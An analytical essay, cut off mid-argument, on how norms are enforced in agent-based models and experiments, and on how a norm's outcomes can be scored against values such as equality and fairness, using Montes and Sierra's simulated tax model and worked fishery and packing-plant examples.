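Robert Axelrod's 1986 paper *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* models enforcement with a "norms game", in which twenty simulated agents get repeated chances to defect. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the other nineteen agents loses 1. The chance that each of them sees the defection varies randomly from one occasion to the next, and the agent knows this chance before deciding whether to defect. An agent that sees a defection can punish it, in which case the punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9.

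Every agent has two traits, boldness and vengefulness. It defects if its boldness is greater than the chance of being seen, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. After four rounds the agents reproduce. Those that did much better than average leave two copies, those that did much worse leave none, and the rest leave one, with occasional random mutations.

Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations, got three quite different results, and concluded that the norm against defecting would usually collapse. Punishers lose 2 points each time they punish, while everyone benefits from the deterrence, so forgiving agents tend to leave more copies of themselves in the next generation.

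He then added a metanorm, a norm about enforcing another norm. Agents could also punish anyone who saw a defection and did not punish it. Each such punishment again lowered the punisher's payoff by 2 and the target's by 9. The norm became established in all five runs.

In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt both games and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations, far more than the computers of 1986 could handle. They confirmed that the norm collapses in the game without metanorms. With metanorms, the norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed in the long run.

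The norm collapses because it works so well at first. When boldness is very low, agents defect only when they are unlikely to be seen. An agent that sees such a defection is also unlikely to be caught ignoring it, so forgiving agents avoid the payoff loss from punishing and leave more copies. In generations with no defections, vengefulness has no effect on payoffs, so it can fall by chance. Once vengefulness is low enough, defectors get higher payoffs again.

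Galan and Izquierdo point out that the model never specifies how much real time a generation represents, so a run of a million generations may still be relevant to a village. They also found faster collapses under other assumptions. Axelrod's punishments for lax enforcers were very severe: an agent can gain at most 3 by defecting in a round but could in principle lose 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo divided both the punisher's loss and the punished agent's loss by ten for these punishments, the norm collapsed quickly. The milder punishments seem more realistic, since people who complain about a latecomer rarely complain about colleagues who say nothing. A different rule for choosing which agents reproduce also made collapse almost certain in the long run.

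Raising the payoff for defecting from 3 to 10 made the norm hold in almost every run. Agents then defected often enough for others to notice who failed to punish, which kept vengefulness high. This suggests that when people are rarely tempted to break a norm, they can stop enforcing it without anyone noticing.

The result also depends on Axelrod giving each agent a single level of vengefulness toward both defectors and lax enforcers. If these were separate traits, an agent could get a higher payoff by punishing defectors but ignoring lax enforcers. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would then be unlikely to last, so the metanorm would move the free-rider problem from punishing defectors to punishing lax enforcers without solving it.

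### Repeated meetings, reputation and wardens

Repeated interaction gives enforcers a better reason to act. Suppose that after each day, Ana and Ben will fish together again with probability r. They understand that both should take little, that a fisher who takes much should be fined, and that if an offence ever goes unpunished, both will take much from then on.

If Ben takes much, fining him costs Ana 1 today. Letting it pass costs her 3 on every later day, because she will earn 3 instead of 6. The expected number of later days is r / (1 − r), so fining him is better when

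3r / (1 − r) > 1,

which means when r is above 0.25. The fishers could also cooperate without fines, but only if r was at least 0.5. Fines therefore help people who are less sure of meeting again. The difficulty is that the fishers need this shared understanding in the first place. Taking much every day and never fining anyone is also an equilibrium.

In a larger village, reputation can also make punishment worthwhile. A fisher who takes little loses 5 when her partner takes much. Fining someone reduces her own payoff by 1, so it is worthwhile if news of the fine reduces the expected number of later offences against her by more than 0.2. People also tend to trust punishers more, as in the experiment that Cross and colleagues simulated. Both effects require that others hear about the punishment and believe that the target deserved it.

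The village could also pay a warden. *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences* suggests that people who lack the resources to punish alone may pool what they have to set up a central authority. If a warden catches half of all offences and imposes a fine of 8, the expected fine is 4 and both fishers take little. Ana and Ben then earn 6 a day more in total, so they are better off if they pay the warden less than 6 a day.

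Fines can't cover a warden's wages, because a warden who deters everyone collects no fines. Charging a fee for a compulsory fishing licence would work better. The warden also needs a reason to be honest, since a fisher who owes a fine of 8 would rather bribe her with 5 to ignore it. In practice, the risk of losing a well-paid post may be reason enough.

A warden may also change what the neighbours do. *Authority or Autonomy?* models groups facing a shared risk and finds that central punishment and punishment by peers both increase collaboration, that peers have a much stronger influence, and that central punishment reduces punishment by peers. If that also holds in the village, an agent that simply added the warden's effect to the existing pressure from neighbours would overestimate what she would achieve.

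### Punishing the wrong person

So far, only offenders have paid fines. Now let d be the probability that the warden fines a fisher who took much, and f the probability that she wrongly fines a fisher who took little, perhaps after an honest but lucky day. The deterrent effect of a fine F is then

(d − f) × F,

because an honest fisher also has to expect some fines. Taking little is the better choice, whatever the other fisher does, if this is greater than 3.

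With d = 0.5, F = 8 and no errors, the effect is 4. If f is 0.2, the effect falls to 2.4, which is too small. The village can compensate by raising the fine to just over 10, but each honest fisher then loses about 2 a day in wrongful fines and keeps about 4. If f is 0.3, the fine has to be above 15. Everyone then complies with the norm, but each fisher loses about 4.5 a day in wrongful fines and keeps about 1.5, half of what they would earn with no rule.

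Errors can also undermine repeated cooperation. If Ana wrongly believes that Ben took a lot and fines him, he has good reason to think she has abandoned their understanding.

### Enforcement works for harmful norms too

The calculation for repeated fishing also works for a bad rule. Suppose the fishers' understanding also requires each of them to throw away fish worth 0.5 every day, for no purpose, with the same fine for failing to do so. Each fisher now earns 5.5 by complying and would earn 5 by taking much and paying the fine, so both comply. Each has a reason to fine the other if r is above about 0.29, so the fishers need to be only slightly more certain of meeting again than they did under the useful rule alone.

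People also enforce costly rules in experiments. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, put 232 students into groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every student received 30 units of money and could put up to 20 of them into a group account. In one version, each unit contributed returned 0.2 to every member, so the contributor lost 0.8, the other three gained 0.6 between them, and the group lost 0.2 overall. In the other version, each unit returned 0.25 to every member, so the group neither gained nor lost.

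In some groups, students could also punish another member by paying 1 unit to take 3 from them. Of the students who had this option, 72% used it at least once. Low contributors received most of the punishment.

| Effect of contributing on the group | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| no gain or loss | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| loss of 0.2 per unit | 0.7 | 3.4 |

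In the wasteful version, the extra contributions cost each student 10.8 units over the experiment, which is small compared with the 600 units each student received. That figure excludes the cost of punishment. Abbink and colleagues report an average punishment total of 39 per group over the first 19 rounds. If those are penalty points, each of which destroys 4 units, punishment cost about 39 units per student, more than three times the loss from contributing. A few very punitive groups raised that average. At the median total of 12, punishment cost about 12 units per student, roughly the same as the loss from contributing.

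In a second experiment, 115 people rated how appropriate each contribution would be in the wasteful version, with a reward for matching the most common rating. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although it was the best choice for the group. Among people who saw the records of groups with punishment, those who saw more punishment tended to judge non-contributors more harshly. An agent that learned what is right by watching who gets punished might make the same mistake.

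The participants were anonymous students playing for an hour, and the researchers can't tell whether the punishers were following a social norm or a personal commitment to generosity. *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* (Kamijo, Kira and Nitta, 2020) found that wasteful contributions also increased when participants could reward each other.

*Human and nonhuman norms* reports considerable disagreement over whether people will accept a personal loss to punish others outside economic games. Everyday punishment often demands less of the punisher than paying to take someone's money, as players do in these games. According to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026), people mostly rely on gossip, exclusion and confrontation, and the first two carry less risk of retaliation because they avoid direct contact with the offender.

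In the packing plant, workers can shun a colleague just by sitting at another table, while a supervisor who fines someone for silence has to gather evidence and face an argument. The harmful norm is easier to enforce, so a model that assumed both were equally easy to enforce would overestimate the official rule's chances.

### Why people enforce norms they dislike

The people doing the shunning in the plant may not even approve of the silence. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) suggest in *The Emperor's Dilemma* that someone who obeys a norm only to fit in may fear looking insincere, and may try to seem sincere by criticising others who break it.

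The simulation has 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Five "true believers" always obey the norm and enforce it when enough of their neighbours break it. The other 995 agents oppose the norm, with convictions spread evenly between 0 and 0.38. The pressure on each agent is the share of its neighbours enforcing the norm minus the share enforcing the opposite. An opponent obeys if this pressure exceeds its conviction. It also enforces the norm if the pressure exceeds its conviction by more than 0.125, which represents the burden of enforcement.

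Suppose three believers live side by side. An opponent next to all three is under a pressure of 3/8 = 0.375, so it enforces the norm if its conviction is below 0.25, which is true of about two-thirds of opponents. Its enforcement adds to the pressure on its neighbours, some of whom start enforcing too, and the norm spreads. Eventually almost all agents obey and enforce the norm even though almost all of them dislike it, and it no longer depends on the believers to keep it going.

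The spread occurred when the five believers lived close together, but not when they were scattered at random or when every agent could observe the whole population. Adding an equal number of immovable opponents to the clustered case did not stop it. Replacing local ties with random ones weakened the spread once more than about 1% of ties were random and prevented it above 10%, because random ties gave agents a more accurate picture of what the population wanted.

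Enforcement of this kind makes a norm harder to remove. Under pluralistic ignorance, people may only imagine that others will punish them, so one person speaking out can end the norm, but in Centola and colleagues' model the punishment is real. If the plant works this way, coworkers may still refuse to eat lunch with a worker who speaks up after reading an anonymous survey. Based on the model, moving workers between shifts might help, because they would hear from people outside their usual group.

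That advice needs testing, because Centola and colleagues know of no empirical work that clearly favours their mechanism over the alternatives. They also cite a study of five vegetarian cooperatives in which local ties made beliefs about the norm more accurate, because members admitted their lapses to friends.

In another version of the simulation, opponents who enforced the norm for long enough came to believe in it, and this caused the norm to collapse. The converts no longer had to hide that they were insincere, so they stopped enforcing the norm, and the pressure on everyone else fell. By the end of the run shown in the paper, two-thirds of the population refused to comply. An agent that measured private support would have seen it rise shortly before compliance fell.

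### Pointless rules as practice

A pointless rule may still be useful if enforcing it teaches agents how to enforce rules. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studied this in a simulated world where agents learn by trial and error to gather berries. Some berries are poisonous, but the harm comes later, so agents struggle to identify the cause. A taboo on these berries helps because punishment by other agents is a much clearer signal than the delayed harm.

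The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry. Agents learned to punish violations and respect taboos faster and more reliably, and they did better in the middle stages of learning, but the advantage was temporary. People may have less to gain, because they join a new group already knowing a great deal about rules, whereas these agents started with no idea of what a taboo is.

This fits with Galan and Izquierdo's finding that a stronger temptation to defect can keep a norm in force, since in both cases enforcement seems to benefit from regular use. It also makes single norms harder to evaluate. An agent that judged the harmless-berry taboo in isolation would find only its drawbacks, uneaten berries and pointless punishments. To find the benefit, it would have to compare outcomes under the whole normative system with and without the taboo.

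### Enforcement by artificial agents

A designer can solve the second-order free-rider problem for artificial agents by building them to ignore the burden of enforcement. But such agents will enforce a bad rule as thoroughly as a good one, and they may punish more than people would, as Cross and colleagues' basic agents did.

Designers can avoid external punishment altogether if they control how the agents make decisions. Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, give simulated vehicles a penalty that they call guilt. The vehicles first learn norms for who goes first at a junction. A vehicle with the right of way then compares its total waiting cost with that of the vehicle it is holding up. Its guilt is

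β × max(other's cost − own cost − c, 0),

where β is its tendency to feel guilt and c is the amount of inequality it tolerates.

Suppose β is 0.5, c is 5, and costs are 15 for the other vehicle and 2 for this one. The guilt is 0.5 × (15 − 2 − 5) = 4. If the vehicle values going first at 10 and giving way at 1, and the gap in costs stays the same, its value for going first falls to 6, then 2, then −2 over three encounters, so it gives way at the fourth. Mashayekhi and colleagues report that guilt can improve total benefits and fairness in simulation.

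The vehicles can do without an enforcer only if they have accurate information about the burdens on each other. A vehicle that exaggerated its waiting time would get through faster. The method also doesn't work for groups whose members come from outside, since nobody can program guilt into the plant's workers or another company's software.

Other systems keep external sanctions but adjust them while running. According to Mashayekhi and colleagues, Dell'Anna and co-authors do this through a central component, and Mashayekhi and colleagues object that the whole system then depends on it. Morris-Martin and colleagues propose that agents request changes to norms from specialised agents, which draft new norms and vote on them before a final authority approves them. An agent might make a request because breaking a norm repeatedly turns out to be its best choice. That could mean that the sanction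 is too weak, that nobody is applying it or that the norm itself is bad, and each problem calls for a different change. Morris-Martin and colleagues report no results.

Automatic adjustment can fail even in the fishery. Suppose a program starts with no fine, raises the expected fine in steps of 0.5, and keeps each change only if the fishers earn more. The first step reduces their earnings from 3 to 2.5 each, because both still take much and now pay fines, so the program returns to zero. It never reaches an expected fine of 4, at which both would earn 6. Adjusting the fine also cannot help if the fishers have to impose it themselves and neither has a reason to.

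### Counting the costs of enforcement

An evaluation that looks only at compliance leaves out what the group paid for it. In the packing plant, the 50-euro fine persuades nine more workers to report faults, which prevents 0.54 injuries a year. Each worker notices three faults a year, so the other costs follow from a few assumptions:

| Item | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| inspector who uncovers one silence in five (assumed salary) | 6,000 euros |
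| shunning of the nine new reporters, at an average cost of 5 euros for each of 27 reports | 135 euros |
| fines on the 27 workers who keep quiet | 810 euros |
| wrongful fines on workers who had not noticed a fault (assumed to be 4) | 200 euros |

The inspector and the shunning cost 6,135 euros, or about 11,400 euros for each injury prevented. The fines move money from workers to the company, so they cancel out when the value being measured is total wealth, but they matter when it is equality. Wrongful fines may deserve extra weight, because many people think punishing an innocent person is worse than taking the same amount in tax.

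The anonymous report box looks better when we include these costs, because it needs no inspector. But it still prevents nothing if workers respond only to fines.

Wrongful sanctions also make up a larger share of all sanctions as compliance improves. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people break a rule. If monitors catch half of the offenders and wrongly accuse 5% of everyone else, they punish 25 guilty people and about 48 innocent ones. If only 10 people break the rule, they punish 5 guilty people and about 50 innocent ones.

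The number of sanctions is a poor guide to how well enforcement works. A year without fines could mean that the threat deters everyone, or that nobody is enforcing the rule. Managers at a plant could find out which by loosening the safety guard on a machine that is switched off, then watching whether anyone reports it and whether coworkers avoid that person at lunch.

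## Scoring a norm's outcomes against values

A forecast gives an agent the possible outcomes and their probabilities. To choose between many norms, the agent also needs a number for how well each norm's outcomes serve a value. Methods for choosing norms often take such numbers as input, but *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* notes that researchers usually overlook the mathematics behind them. It names one exception, *Value alignment* (2021), in which Sierra, Osman and colleagues calculate a norm's support for a value from the states of the world that the norm leads to, using a model they first presented in 2019. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) used this idea to search automatically for good norms. They tested the method on a simulated tax system and published enough figures for readers to check how well it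 works.

### Value functions and the alignment formula

A value function scores the states of one particular system from −1, for a state that strongly opposes the value, to +1, for a state that strongly promotes it. A score of 0 is neutral. The designer writes the function, and so decides what the value means in that system. Montes and Sierra define the alignment of a normative system N with a value v as

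Algn(N, v) = E[f_v(outcome under N)].

Here f_v is the value function, and E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The two fishers, who face an expected fine of 2.5 for taking a lot, each take a lot half the time. Equality can be scored with the function 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index. On a quarter of days both take little and earn 6 each, and on another quarter both take a lot and earn 0.5 each. Equality scores 1 on all these days because the fishers earn the same amount. On the other half of days, one earns 6.5 and the other 1, which gives a Gini index of 0.37 and a score of 0.27. The rule's alignment with equality is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.63.

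Both fishers earn 3.5 on average, so an agent that scored their average earnings would get a perfect score of 1. The formula avoids this mistake by scoring each outcome first and then averaging the scores.

The example also shows that a value function depends closely on its system. With only two people, the Gini index can't exceed 0.5, so a day on which one fisher took everything would score 0, which is supposed to mean neutral. In a group of 200, the same formula would give complete inequality a score of −0.99. The equality score is also the same whether both fishers earn 6 or both earn 0.5.

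An agent can rarely list every outcome, so it estimates the average score by running Monte Carlo simulations and averaging the scores of their final states. Montes and Sierra use 500 runs of ten steps each. Since all scores lie between −1 and +1, the standard error of this average is at most about 0.045, which is small enough to tell a good norm from a poor one but may be too large to rank two norms whose scores differ by 0.01.

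### Scoring the last state or the whole path

Sierra and colleagues don't score single states. They use a preference function, Prf(s, s′), which gives a number from −1 to +1 for how much better state s′ is than state s. The agent samples x paths of l steps each, adds up the preferences for every step, and divides by the total number of steps:

Algn ≈ (1 / (x × l)) × Σ Prf(s, s′).

Montes and Sierra (2021) explain in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* that they score the last state instead because they want to know how good the group's final situation is, regardless of how the group got there.

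A score based on changes measures improvement, so a norm that keeps a good situation good can get an oddly neutral score. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, use the path formula to compare two norms for a self-driving car, "always drive slow" and "drive fast when safe". Under the first norm, the car starts safe and stays safe, so nothing changes and the norm's alignment with safety is 0. Under the second, the car can go from safe to unsafe to an accident, and the alignment is about −0.22. The ranking is sensible, but a value function that gave the safe state +1 would give the first norm +1 instead of 0.

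Even when an agent scores every step, the intermediate steps can have no effect on the total. Suppose the preference between two states is the difference between their scores, and a group's scores run from 0.2 to −0.6 to 0.5. The changes, −0.8 and +1.1, add up to 0.3, which is the last score minus the first, so the low score in the middle doesn't affect the total. If all paths start in the same state and have the same length, this method ranks norms exactly as scoring the last state does. To make the middle score count, the agent could average the scores of all the states or take the lowest one. Montes and Sierra mention both options.

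In the packing plant, an agent that scored security by the number of unrepaired faults on 31 December would miss an injury in March. It could account for the injury and still score only the last state if that state included a running count of injuries. So a designer who scores only last states has to decide in advance which past events the state should record.

The score also depends on the length of the run. The fishers' rule scores 0.63 on equality over a single day, but about 0.96 over a hundred days if the agent scores the fishers' total earnings, because good and bad luck largely even out. The right length depends on whether the fishers can save, since a fisher who can't afford food today gains little from equal totals in three months.

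### Several formulas for equality

The formula used to measure a value can determine which norm scores best. Sierra and colleagues show this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players get 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets 0. They compare no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a graduated tax that takes nothing from a gain of 3, 3 from a gain of 6, and 5 from a gain of 9.

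Suppose Ana always cooperates, while Ben cooperates in one round and defects in the next. Without tax, Ana ends with 6 and Ben with 15. The flat tax leaves them with 4 and 10, and the graduated tax with 3 and 7. One of the formulas measures inequality as the gap between their totals divided by the larger total, which gives 0.6 without tax, 0.6 with the flat tax and 0.57 with the graduated tax. The flat tax leaves inequality unchanged by this measure because it reduces both totals in the same proportion.

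Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 paths of ten rounds, with one player always cooperating and the other choosing at random, and found the same ranking. They then changed the formula to measure only the cooperator's gain. Having no tax now ranked first and the graduated tax ranked last. With two intermediate formulas, which mix equality with personal gain, no norm stood out. They were not studying strategy, so the players in these simulations never respond to the taxes. Their calculation treats every transition as equally likely, and they leave the effect of this assumption to later work. Barez and Torr also treat all paths as equally likely, which is a serious problem when the value is safety, because a rare accident then counts as much as a common one.

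### The tax model

The 2022 model has 200 agents, who start with random amounts of wealth between 0 and 100. At every step, the program ranks them by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. Four norms determine what happens next:

- Collection sets a tax rate for each group, as a percentage of current wealth. The money goes into a common fund, which then grows by 5%.
- Redistribution sets the share of the fund that each group gets back. Members of a group split their share equally.
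- Detection sets the probability of catching an agent that evades tax. It can't exceed one half, to reflect how hard it is to catch evaders.
- Fines set the extra percentage that a caught evader pays on top of the tax.

Ten of the 200 agents try to evade tax at every step, and the rest always pay. A tax code sets the numbers for the four norms: five tax rates, five shares, a detection probability and a fine.

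Montes and Sierra score equality as 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index of wealth. They take fairness to mean that evaders should suffer for evading, and score it as twice the share of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth, minus 1. Before any norms apply, equality scores 0.34 and fairness −0.59. Both scores are close to what one would expect, since uniformly distributed wealth has a Gini index of about one third and roughly one evader in five starts in the poorest fifth.

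Montes and Sierra search for good tax codes with a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates natural selection. It starts with 100 random codes, then repeatedly draws two at random, keeps the better one as a parent, finds a second parent the same way, and blends their numbers to make new codes. The five best codes of each generation survive unchanged. They chose this method because it needs only the score of each code, whereas many other methods need a formula for how the score changes with each number.

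The search ran four times, each time with a different target. One target was a combined score, which multiplies equality by fairness and is set negative if both are negative. Another was the lower of the equality and fairness scores.

| Target of the search | Tax rates, poorest to richest group (%) | Shares returned, poorest to richest group (%) | Detection (%) | Fine (%) | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
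| equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44 | 61 | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45 | 56 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| combined score | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31 | 77 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| lower of the two scores | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45 | 85 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The best combined score was 0.66.

The equality code takes similar percentages from everyone and returns similar amounts to most groups. It brings the Gini index down to about 0.025, but it does not hold evaders back. Only 36% of them end up in the poorest group, and in the sample run that Montes and Sierra plot, most evaders become the richest agents.

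The fairness code puts more than 96% of evaders in the poorest group, even though its fine is lower than the equality code's. It does this by taking about two thirds of the wealth of the two richest groups, where evaders who escape detection end up, and returning the largest share to the middle group, which consists mostly of honest agents. The poorest group pays almost no tax and gets almost nothing back, so an evader who falls into it stays there.

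Montes and Sierra call two values compatible to degree d under a tax code if the code scores at least d on both. Equality and fairness are compatible to degree −0.28 under the equality code and 0.60 under the fairness code. The fairness code's degree is higher because taking so much from the rich also narrows the wealth distribution, even though the fairness score doesn't measure equality. The search for the highest degree of compatibility reached 0.74.

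### The Shapley value of a norm

A designer may also want to know how much each norm in a tax code contributes to the code's alignment. Montes and Sierra measure this with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its members. A norm's Shapley value is the average change in alignment when that norm joins the ones before it, taken over every order in which the norms could come into force.

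In the packing plant, the fine for silence and the inspector together prevent 0.54 injuries a year. If workers respond only to expected fines, neither prevents any injuries alone, because the expected fine is zero without both. The inspector gets credit for all 0.54 if the fine is added first, and the fine gets it if the inspector is added first. Averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 0.27.

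For the equality code, the Shapley values are 0.50 for collection, 0.07 for detection, 0.03 for redistribution and 0.01 for fines. They add up to 0.61, the improvement from 0.34 without norms to 0.95 with all four. For the fairness code, the values are 0.46 for detection, 0.45 for redistribution, 0.42 for fines and 0.19 for collection.

Montes and Sierra take the equality figures as support for their idea that the wealth distribution shrinks right after the agents pay their taxes. But a simple example suggests that redistribution reduces inequality more than the taxes do. Take one typical agent from each group, with wealth of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Their Gini index is 0.32. The equality code's taxes leave them with 8, 21.3, 37, 45.5 and 65.7, and a Gini index of 0.31. The index barely changes because, although most gaps between the agents narrow, everyone's wealth falls too. If the fund then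 grows by 5% and each agent gets an equal share of it, they have 23.2, 36.5, 52.2, 60.7 and 80.9, and the index falls to 0.22.

Redistribution scores so low because Montes and Sierra remove a norm from the code by replacing its numbers with a baseline that leaves an otherwise unregulated society unchanged. For taxes, detection and fines the baseline is zero, but for redistribution it is an equal share for every group. So even without the redistribution norm, the fund still moves money from rich to poor. The value of 0.03 measures only what the code gains by departing from equal shares. If a government took this to mean that redistribution hardly matters and kept the money, it would lose most of the gain in equality.

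### Testing the tax model on its own example

The fairness score does not measure what happens to honest agents, so it can reward outcomes that few people would call fair. It depends only on how many evaders are in the poorest group, which has 40 places and therefore always contains at least 30 honest agents. Under the fairness code this group receives 2% of the common fund, although it is a fifth of the population. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that the code impoverishes many law-abiding agents, most of whom end up in the lower half of the wealth range.

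The score also depends only on rank, so an evader who is slightly poorer than everyone else counts the same as one who is destitute. Comparing the average wealth of evaders with that of honest agents who started in the same position would better reflect the idea that evasion shouldn't be profitable.

A second problem is that the agents never change their behaviour. Whatever the tax or fine, honest agents pay and evaders evade, so a fine can make an evader poorer but can't deter anyone.

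An evader who gets caught can lose at most everything it owns. Under the fairness code that the search found, the detection probability is 45%, so evading costs an agent at most 45% of its wealth per step on average. Honest agents in the two richest groups pay 72% and 66%, so a self-interested agent in either group, looking one step ahead, would do better by evading. Under the code found for the combined score, the detection probability is only 31%, and every group except the poorest pays at least 56%. If the agents decided for themselves whether to pay, as in the deterrence model, four fifths of the society would have a reason to evade.

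Montes and Sierra deliberately left these decisions out to avoid extra variables and concentrate on the search for norms. They warn that the model is a toy, not a guide to real tax policy. Their method also works with agents that decide for themselves, and they expect the best norms to depend on how the agents reason and on the mix of agents in the society. Montes and colleagues later applied value functions to the outcomes of games that their software builds from written rules, and in those games the predicted behaviour does respond to the rules. A fair test would rerun the tax search with agents that weigh the tax against the expected cost of evasion. The codes with very high taxes and modest detection would probably do much worse.

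The search finds good codes but isn't guaranteed to find the best ones. It stops as soon as a code scores above 0.9, after 50 generations without improvement, or after 500 generations in total. The searches for equality and fairness passed 0.9, so better codes may exist. The other two never reached 0.9, so they must have stopped at one of the generation limits, which doesn't rule out better codes either.

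The best score may also be slightly too high, because a search that compares thousands of noisy estimates tends to pick codes that were lucky in their samples. For three of the four published codes, the combined score is within 0.02 of equality multiplied by fairness. For the fourth, which the search selected for its combined score, the combined score is 0.66 and the product is 0.62 (0.71 × 0.88). This larger gap may reflect luck, but it could also arise because the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages. Either way, an agent should score the winning code again on fresh simulations before relying on its score.

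### Combining several values

Most norms help one value more than another, so the agent needs a way to combine the scores, and the formula it uses can change the winner. Suppose that management is choosing between cameras at every machine and an anonymous box for reports, with these invented scores:

| Norm | Security | Privacy | Average | Lower score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cameras | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
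| report box | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The cameras score higher on the average, and the box scores higher on both of the other formulas. With an average, a large gain in security can make up for a loss of privacy. Using the lower score prevents this, but the result then depends only on the worst value, so raising the box's security score to 0.95 would not change its result. With a weighted average, the cameras score higher if security has more than about 44% of the weight.

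The four tax codes show the same thing. The code for the combined score has the highest average, 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the compromise code. But the compromise code does best on whichever value it serves less well, scoring 0.74 there, compared with 0.71 for the code for the combined score. None of the four codes beats another on both values, so the scores alone don't determine which is best.

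Montes and Sierra chose to multiply the scores because they wanted a formula that gives a high result only if both values do well. This works as intended when both scores are positive, but when one is negative, lowering the other can raise the product. With equality at 0.95 and fairness at −0.28, the product is about −0.27. If equality fell to 0.10 with fairness unchanged, the product would rise to about −0.03. An agent that started from a bad position and improved the combined score in small steps might therefore begin by increasing inequality.

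This flaw may explain a result that Montes and Sierra found surprising. In the code for the combined score, tax collection has a Shapley value of 0.00, compared with 0.27 for redistribution, 0.25 for detection and 0.31 for fines. Yet the code taxes most agents at more than half their wealth. Without norms, equality is positive and fairness is negative. If taxes were added first and raised equality to 0.9 without affecting fairness, the product would fall from about −0.20 to −0.53. If taxes were added after the norms that push evaders down, the product would rise. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which norms can be added, so these effects could cancel out. Montes and Sierra found that adding a norm sometimes lowers this code's combined score, and they point out that in such cases a Shapley value of zero doesn't mean that the norm has no effect.

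The order of averaging and taking the lower score also matters. If a norm is equally likely to score 1 on equality and −1 on fairness or the reverse, each value averages 0, so the lower of the two averages is 0. But the lower score is −1 in both outcomes, so the average of the lower scores is −1. Montes and Sierra's compromise search uses the lower of the averages, and they note that the two calculations generally differ. The average of the lower scores seems the better guide for a group that will live under the norm once, because the group will experience only one of the possible outcomes.

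An agent can also postpone choosing a formula by keeping every norm that no other norm beats on all values and letting people choose among them. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) searches for tax norms with evolutionary algorithms that optimize for several objectives at once, in one scenario with two values and another with five. The results depended on the algorithm used. With five values, many unbeaten norms may remain, so somebody still has to decide which values matter most.

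### Learning value functions and keeping them up to date

All of these methods need somebody to write the value function, and the fairness score shows how easily a reasonable-looking formula can go wrong. Researchers have recently tried to learn values from people instead, as in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) and *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In preference-based learning, people compare pairs of outcomes and a program looks for a scoring formula that fits their choices. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals that would explain people's behaviour.

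Asking people to compare societies could have revealed the problem with the tax model's fairness score. The formula gives a score of 1 to two societies whose evaders are all in the poorest group, even if honest agents are comfortable in the first and impoverished in the second. Most people would probably call the first fairer. Learning from behaviour is riskier, since people such as the packing plant's workers may follow a norm they privately reject.

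*HAVA* (2025) scores an agent's conduct over time by giving it a reputation that falls when it violates a norm and recovers over a set number of steps. The same action can therefore score differently depending on what the agent did before. A score based only on the last state would not reflect this difference unless the state recorded the agent's history. The system combines written safety and legal rules with social norms learned from data about a society, and the written rules take priority when the two conflict. But *HAVA* measures how well an agent follows norms, not whether those norms are good. If the plant had no written rule about faults, a robot trained this way could lose reputation for reporting a loose guard.

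Even an accurate score can go out of date. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) considers systems in which people and software act together under shared norms. It defines an equilibrium as a fit between the members' values and the norms. The equilibrium doesn't last, because members come and go and both values and norms change. The paper treats detecting a mismatch systematically as an open problem. An agent could at least recalculate the alignment at regular intervals, with new data on who is in the group and how they behave.

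Repeating the calculation can take a lot of computation. In the tax model, one generation of the search needs up to 100 × 500 = 50,000 simulated runs, and the limit of 500 generations allows 25 million. Each run has 200 agents and ten steps, so the total could reach 50 billion moves. This is feasible when the agents follow fixed rules, but it would be impractical if each move required a call to a language model. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) recommends first using simple mathematical models to find the conditions under which the risks are greatest, then simulating only those conditions with language-model agents. For the tax codes, that could mean searching with simple agents that evade whenever it pays, then testing only the best few codes with language-model agents.

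## Whether a norm is good only because of its outcomes

A forecast and a value function can together show that a norm leads to good outcomes. Montes and colleagues also claim that a norm is good only because of its outcomes. No simulation can settle this, because it is a claim about what matters morally. A designer still has to decide whether to accept it, since an agent that judges norms only by their outcomes has no grounds for rejecting a norm whose outcomes score well.

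### The argument for the outcome view

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A value picks out certain states of affairs as desirable.
2. Putting a norm into force changes how likely a group is to reach each state.
3. So a norm is good, by the standard of that value, to the extent that it makes the desirable states more likely.

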